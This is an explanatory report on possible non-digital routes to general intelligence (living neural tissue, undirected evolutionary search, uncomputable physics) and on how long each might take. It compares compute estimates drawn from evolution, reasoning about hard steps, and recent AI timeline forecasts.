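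Training living neural tissue to general intelligence would take longer than the tissue survives. According to Talavera and Ulmann, organoids last from about 100 days to 15 months or a little more, and Nexithon Technologies gives a lifespan of six months for the neurons in a CL1. A child of 15 months has barely begun to talk. Developers can copy a digital network exactly in minutes, but nobody can copy the strengths of all the connections in a culture into a new one, so what the culture has learned is lost when it dies.

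Getting information in and out of an organoid is also hard. *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) explains that a flat chip picks up signals only from the part of the organoid that touches it, even though the densest commercial chips have 26,400 electrodes. Laboratories have tried raised electrodes, but these reach only 40 to 100 micrometres into the tissue, well short of the centre of an organoid half a millimetre across. They have also tried needle-like probes, which go deeper but can damage the tissue, and soft shells that fold around the outside. Flexible meshes, which become part of the organoid as it grows, look the most promising for larger tissue because they can spread through it without cutting it.

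Poor repeatability is another weakness. Organoids grown under the same conditions differ in their cells and structure. In the Braille experiment, accuracy ranged from 57% to 67% depending on which organoid the program read. Edwards notes that a culture may also do well one day and worse another. Combining several cultures reduces this variation somewhat, but a method that works on one culture has to work on others before anyone can build on it.

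Training is probably the biggest gap. When developers train an artificial network, a program calculates how each connection should change to reduce the error. Nobody can do that with living neurons, so researchers can only deliver pulses or chemicals and hope that the connections change usefully. Predictable and random pulses were enough to train cultures on Pong and the grid, but there is no sign yet that a culture could learn a language or a trade this way.

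It's also unclear how long cultures retain what they learn. In the grid experiment, performance improved from the third of five short rounds, but Zhou and colleagues avoid calling this memory and can't rule out lingering effects of earlier stimulation. A culture that still remembered a task after a month's rest would be a real advance.

Success would bring a different obstacle, because tissue complex enough to think might also be able to suffer. Talavera and Ulmann expect that if researchers found consciousness in more complex organoids, governments could ban computers made from them.

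### Living tissue is not digital, but it may still be computable

Neurons' voltages vary continuously, and neurons sometimes fire without any stimulus and can respond differently to identical pulses. Living tissue is therefore "non-algorithmic" in the weak senses that it is partly random and nobody designed the rules it follows.

No experiment shows tissue doing anything uncomputable. Ordinary programs can play Pong, recognise vowels, read Braille and find their way around a grid, and with enough training they often do better than the cultures. Zhou and colleagues model a culture as a function from pulses to spikes whose parameters change with its activity. A program could imitate that in principle, using random numbers for the noise, although finding the right function would be very hard.

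Jaeger could still be right that the first general intelligence will come from a biological laboratory. That could happen because evolved neurons learn efficiently, even if everything they do is computable. But engineers might be able to copy this efficiency without keeping cells alive. *Neuromorphic Devices and Computing for Sensing, Memory, and Control* (Zhu, Schaffer and Yang, 2026) reviews electronic parts that imitate neurons, including materials whose electrical resistance changes with use and stays changed when the power is off. Like a brain, such parts store information where they process it, which saves energy.

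### Undirected search

The search for a mind that nobody designs needs no new physics or biology. It needs:

1. Enough computation to run the search. This exists for short searches that start from trained models, but nobody knows how much a complete search would take.
2. An environment rich enough to keep setting new problems. This exists only in part.
3. A way to recognise success. Good tests exist for many finished abilities, but it is much harder to recognise a useful early step.

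Language models have made all three requirements easier to meet, though they have probably helped least with computation. Evolution had to begin with no intelligence, but a search that starts with a language model doesn't have to rediscover language or arithmetic. The model can also suggest sensible changes, as one did in the Darwin Gödel Machine. But testing each candidate takes much more computation than copying a simple simulated creature.

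The environment used to be a clear weakness. The agent AdA, for example, ran short of rich enough tasks. A language model can now write new tasks, games and simulated worlds instead of choosing from a fixed list, and agents like those in *TerraLingua* can add to one another's surroundings. This is a large improvement, but the new tasks may be variations on what people have already written, and a text-based world leaves out most of what a body has to deal with.

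Evolution produced intelligence without anyone having to recognise it, because organisms that survived left descendants. Researchers with limited computing power have to choose which candidates to keep. A language model can help by reading thousands of results and picking out the interesting ones. But it might miss a good idea that looks like nonsense, and a long search is likely to find useless candidates that the model rates highly.

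All this help makes the search more directed, and much of that direction comes from people if the search starts from a model trained on human writing and uses another such model to select what is interesting. General intelligence found this way would be partly a product of ordinary training, so it wouldn't support the claim that intelligence can arise only without design. It could still surprise everyone, and outsiders would have less warning of it than of progress with tissue or physics, because AI companies already have the hardware and models to try this approach.

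### What to watch for

| Route | Step | Present state | Earliest sign of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable physics | Theory | Incomplete | A precise law for how nature selects the outcome of a collapse, with predictions that differ from the usual quantum odds |
| | Demonstration | None | Independent laboratories find the predicted difference |
| | Control | None | A device answers hard questions that outsiders choose and can check |
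| | Use in thinking | None | A system learns things with the device that it can't learn without it |
| Living tissue | Signals and simple feedback | Exist | Laboratories with no commercial interest repeat the CL1 results |
| | Size and blood supply | Small tissue with no circulation | Working blood vessels keep thick tissue healthy all the way through |
| | Lifespan | Months to a little over a year | A culture keeps a learned skill for a year |
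| | Input and output | Few channels, mostly at the surface | A culture learns from camera images instead of a few simple signals |
| | Repeatability | Results vary between cultures and from day to day | The same settings work on most new cultures in another laboratory |
| | Reliable training | Very simple tasks only | One culture learns several unrelated tasks without losing the earlier ones |
| Undirected search | Computation | Enough for short searches from trained models | A search keeps improving for months instead of levelling off |
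| | Rich environment | Partial, and better with language models | A system keeps inventing tasks that its best agents can learn but haven't mastered |
| | Recognising success | Good for finished abilities, weak for early steps | A search finds an ability nobody asked for, and independent tests confirm it |

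## How the time to such a route is estimated

To estimate when an undirected search could produce general intelligence, forecasters can estimate how much computation evolution used and when people could afford as much. Such a search is "non-algorithmic" only in the sense that nobody designs the result. If intelligence requires uncomputable physics, forecasters have nothing comparable to measure, so they have to go by how long other open problems took to solve. Both methods depend heavily on numbers that nobody knows.

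### Counting evolution's computation

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a long draft report on when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her estimates assumes that making such an AI takes as much computation as all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past performed. Nuño Sempere quotes the derivation in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*:

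1. The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds.
2. Most animals with neurons are tiny. About 10^21 nematode worms are alive at any time, and each worm's nervous system does the equivalent of about 10^4 FLOP a second. Together they do 10^25 FLOP a second.
3. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

Leaving out larger animals makes little difference to the estimate. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP a second, so 7 billion people together perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP a second, slightly less than the worms. There were also no people for nearly all of evolution.

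Sempere objects that the estimate covers only neurons. Neurons respond to their surroundings, so anyone who simulated evolution would also have to simulate a world, just as a Go program has to keep track of the board. Sempere gives no new total but estimates that the video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP a second. If 5,000 worms shared each world of that size, the worlds would use 10^8 FLOP a second per worm, 10,000 times as much as the worm's neurons, and the total would rise to about 10^45 FLOP.

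*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* goes much further, arguing that neurons have no special status in evolution because natural selection acts on whole organisms in their environment. It therefore counts atoms, assuming one calculation per atom per second. It multiplies 10^28 atoms per person by 10^10 people, then by 10^6 to include other life and the surroundings. The post mistakenly gives a total of 10^70 FLOP. Its factors multiply to 10^44 atoms, which gives 10^60 FLOP over 10^16 seconds.

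A search for intelligence seems unlikely to need a simulation of every atom. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. They assume 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each, then multiply by ten to cover other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. Simulating a billion years of their activity in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The total is 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP, although the factors they list put the lower end nearer 3 × 10^41, close to Cotra's figure.

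*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, revises Cotra's figure downward. It converts the energy the Earth gets from the Sun into FLOP at the efficiency of a human body or a human brain, which gives upper limits of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40. These look far too low for limits based on sunlight. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts and a brain runs on about 20, so at Cotra's 10^15 FLOP a second per brain, 10^16 seconds of sunlight could power nearly 10^47 FLOP. The paper's calculation must either exclude all but about a millionth of the sunlight or contain an error, so it gives little reason to lower Cotra's figure.

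Converting these numbers to energy helps show how large they are. The roboticist Alan Winfield multiplies the energy needed to simulate and test one creature by the number of creatures in each generation and the number of generations. In *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, he guesses 10^17 joules for one creature with a human-sized brain and, "very optimistically", a million creatures in all. The total is nearly 200 years of the world's energy use at the 2010 rate. The million is little more than a placeholder, and natural evolution tested vastly more creatures. On chips that do about 10^12 FLOP per joule, Cotra's 10^41 FLOP would take nearly 200 million years of world energy use at that rate.

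### How many doublings remain

AI companies seldom publish the size of their largest training runs, so the 2026 figure has to be estimated. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's report, says that GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and that computation for the largest runs has since grown by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Six years at that rate gives about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The true figure could be several times larger or smaller, which would change the counts below by two or three doublings.

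| What the estimate covers | FLOP | Doublings from 2 × 10^26 | Years at 3.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy at the body's efficiency (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2 × 10^40 | 47 | 25 |
| Neurons (Cotra) | 10^41 | 49 | 26 |
| Neurons and simple worlds | 10^45 | 62 | 34 |
| Very detailed neurons (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10^51 | 84 | 45 |
| Every atom | 10^60 | 112 | 61 |

The last column assumes that growth never slows, which is very unlikely. Much of the recent growth came from companies spending more, and spending can't outgrow the economy for long. Cotra capped spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP and also assumed limits on how far chips and algorithms would improve. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* reports that, under the evolution estimate with those limits, the chance of an affordable training run reaches 50% only around 2090 and barely rises after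 that.

Better algorithms would shorten the wait, because they reduce the computation a task needs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates for language models, all of which put the reduction at a factor of roughly three or four a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a factor of 16 to 60 a year for matching what an earlier model could do. If an evolutionary search became three times as efficient every year while computation grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, 49 doublings would take about 14 years. But nobody has shown that evolutionary search improves at the same rate as language models.

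Engineers could also skip much of what evolution did. Much of natural selection went into things like immune systems, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, a range too wide to be much of a forecast. Starting from 10^41 FLOP, the first saving leaves 32 doublings and the second leaves 16. The third leaves 10^16 FLOP, which one modern chip can do in about ten seconds, and if that were enough, somebody would probably have evolved a mind by accident already.

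10^41 might still be useful as an upper bound on the computation needed. If evolution took that much computation to produce people, a search with the same resources should have a good chance of producing something similar, unless evolution was extraordinarily lucky.

### Whether evolution was lucky

Every civilisation that evolved will find that evolution produced intelligence on its planet, whether that happens on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000. So the fact that people exist doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. It affects the estimate because if intelligence appears on one planet in k, someone repeating evolution should expect to need about k attempts. Odds of one in a million would raise the estimate from 10^41 FLOP to 10^47, adding 20 doublings.

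How much the effect weakens the estimate depends on an unsettled question about how people should reason from their own existence. Suppose a fair coin decides whether ten people exist (heads) or a thousand (tails), each in a numbered room, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you had been picked at random from the people who exist. On heads everyone is in the first ten rooms, but on tails only 1% are, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours the outcome with more people, also by a factor of 100, so the two factors cancel and heads and tails are equally likely.

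The self-indication assumption almost removes the problem. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more observers like us, so our existence is very strong evidence that it does. The odds might still be worse than one success per solar system, but only by some orders of magnitude. This conclusion hardly depends on any biological evidence, which is a drawback. The same assumption also makes it certain that there are infinitely many observers like us, provided one gave the idea any chance beforehand, and many people would take that as a reason to distrust the assumption.

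Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence isn't evidence either way, so the evidence has to come from other facts about life on Earth, such as its timing. A step in evolution is hard if it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. When n hard steps must happen in order, the chance of completing them all within time t is proportional to t^n. So among the planets that succeed within their habitable period T, the fraction that finish by time t is (t/T)^n.

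People appeared after about 80% of the Earth's habitable period, with roughly 1.1 billion years left. If there were seven hard steps, 0.8^7, or 21%, of successful planets would finish that early, compared with only about two in ten billion if there were 100. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and the same model implies at most one in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

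But the timing of the steps doesn't show how hard each one was. The economist Robin Hanson compares evolution to people who have one hour to pick five locks, where we hear only from those who succeed. They will have spent about a quarter of an hour on each difficult lock, whether it normally takes ten hours or a million years. If the Earth got through five steps that each had one chance in a thousand, someone repeating evolution would need about 10^15 attempts. That would require another 50 doublings, as many as Cotra's figure already requires.

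A programmer who starts with simulated neurons wouldn't need some of that luck, because they don't have to repeat the origin of life or of complex cells. Octopuses also make it less likely that the later steps were very hard. Their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet they separately evolved memory and tool use, as crows and elephants did. Luck may still have mattered in the first nervous systems, which evolved only once, and in the last stretch from crow-like abilities to human ones. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence moderately supports the view that intelligence isn't exceedingly hard to evolve. That seems fair, but it doesn't make 10^41 FLOP a safe upper limit.

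### A discovery nobody has made

Uncomputable physics needs a different method, because nobody can say how much work remains. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, builds one from a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the Sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. Davidson treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Let 1/N be the chance you would have given the first year before anyone started. In the simplest version, each failure lowers the chance for the following year slightly:

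- After n years without success, the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n).
- The chance of another failure is (N + n − 1)/(N + n), then (N + n)/(N + n + 1) for the year after, and so on.
- Multiplying m of these fractions cancels nearly everything and leaves (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1).
- The chance of success within m more years is therefore m/(N + n + m − 1).

Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind* came out in 1989, so n is 37. In the last column, n is 65 because the count starts from Lucas's 1961 paper.

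| Chance assumed for the first year | Chance within 20 more years, counting from 1989 | Counting from 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 34% | 23% |
| 1/50 | 19% | 15% |
| 1/100 | 13% | 11% |
| 1/300 | 6% | 5% |
| 1/1,000 | 2% | 2% |

The result depends mostly on the first column. Laplace's own rule uses N = 2, which is much too optimistic. It would have given the search a 50% chance of success in its first year and 91% within ten, and ambitious research almost never goes that well. Its answer also changes with something as trivial as the length of a trial. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance of success within ten years becomes 99%.

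With a more sensible N, we learn very little from 37 years of failure. If N is 300, those years lower the estimated yearly chance of a discovery only from 1/300 to 1/337. Someone who thinks a discovery is very unlikely in the next 20 years must therefore have expected a long wait from the start.

Davidson chose N by comparing AGI (artificial general intelligence) with other problems. Eleven ambitious technologies that researchers eventually achieved took a median of 75 years, and mathematicians solve about one in 170 notable open conjectures each year. He settled on about a 1/300 chance of achieving AGI in the first year, considered anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 reasonable, and called all his comparisons fairly weak.

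They are even weaker for uncomputable physics, which may not exist. People already knew from brains that general intelligence was possible, but nobody has shown that nature does anything uncomputable. With a 10% prior probability that such physics exists and N = 300, the chance of finding it within 20 years is only about 0.5%. That figure covers only the first discovery, and people would still have to build a controllable device and then a working mind.

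The formula suits living tissue somewhat better, since brains prove that tissue can think. If the count starts with the Pong experiment in 2022, so that n is 4, the chance of success within 20 years is about 27% for N = 50 and 6% for N = 300. These estimates are also little more than guesses, and they ignore evidence about which steps are missing. At present, that evidence should probably lower the estimates.

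### Why the forecast of the 2050s failed

Cotra gave her evolution estimate a weight of only 10%. She gave most of the weight to estimates based on the human brain, such as the computation needed to train a neural network as powerful as a brain, which she put at 10^32 to 10^37 FLOP. She combined the estimates with her forecasts for spending, chip prices and algorithms. According to Epoch AI's summary, the result was about an 8% chance of AI with the impact of the Industrial Revolution before 2030 and a 47% chance before 2050.

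Astral Codex Ten judges that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and attributes most of the error to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years, and assumed that progress would be slower on harder problems. It was faster, because there was more left to improve. Cotra had said that she researched this part of her model least.

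She expected effective computation, which combines the amount of computing with its efficiency, to grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew about 10.7 times a year. Over six years, that difference compounds to nearly 700-fold. Davidson published an updated version of the model in 2023, with a median date of 2043. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into it in 2025, that date moved to 2030.

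Critics had mostly attacked the strange biological comparisons, but these turned out to matter less. If the review keeps only the most plausible one, a human brain that plans hours to days ahead, the forecast barely changes. Exponential growth explains why. At 10.7 times a year, a target 1,000 times larger takes only about three more years to reach, whereas an error in the growth rate does more damage every year. So for evolutionary search too, the rate at which methods improve may matter more than whether the target is 10^41 or 10^45 FLOP. (The review itself gives 10^45 for Cotra's evolution estimate, but her derivation gives 10^41.)

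AI models were proving major theorems in 2026 after training runs about 15 orders of magnitude smaller than the evolution estimate of 10^41 FLOP. But those models learned from human writing, an advantage that a search starting from nothing would not have, so their success does not directly test the estimate.

### Current forecasts for digital AI

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, now expects advanced digital AI very soon. On 10 November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company would rather rely on such AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would easily count as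 general intelligence in the sense used here.

Less than three months earlier, the most bullish member of the group had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI progress was at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI itself. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even in their most aggressive earlier forecast, they had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

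They then used several methods to estimate the date. Simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to the simulated histories that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median of February 2027. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of these methods use data from the same company, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

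Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. Croxton reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz says in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026) that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many sceptics remain.

The AI Futures Project has sometimes predicted progress too early. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Most other people underestimated progress. Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that AI experts had underestimated it, and that superforecasters, who have the best record on world events, had underestimated it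 most.

The forecast dates are unstable. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The forecasts could easily be wrong by several years, but they would have to be wrong by decades for evolution from scratch or uncomputable physics to look like the faster route.

### Whether digital AI would shorten the wait

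Of these routes, undirected search would probably benefit most from digital AI. AI systems could invent more efficient search methods and test them immediately on existing hardware. If those methods cut the computation needed by ten orders of magnitude, Cotra's estimate would fall from 10^41 to 10^31 FLOP, which is about eight years away if computation keeps growing 3.6 times a year. But by then digital AI might already have general intelligence, and people would have much less reason to evolve another one.

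Davidson's formula can be applied to uncomputable physics using research effort instead of years. When Davidson counted researcher-years, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 doubled from 4% to 8%, because the field was growing so quickly. If AI did as much work on uncomputable physics in the next 20 years as people would do in 200 at the present rate, the chance of a discovery would rise from 6% to 37%, assuming N = 300. For someone who gave such physics only a 10% chance of existing at the start, it would rise from 0.5% to about 3%, because more research can't find a process that doesn't exist. The extra research might still give people better reasons to stop looking.

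Experiments would also limit how much AI could speed up the work. An AI could propose a law for quantum collapse in an afternoon, but physicists would still have to build the apparatus and collect the data. The limit is stricter for living tissue, because cells take time to grow and learn. AI could help design blood vessels, electrodes and training methods, and might run thousands of cultures in parallel. But if tissue needed anything like a human childhood to become generally intelligent, the first success would still come years after researchers had solved all the other problems.
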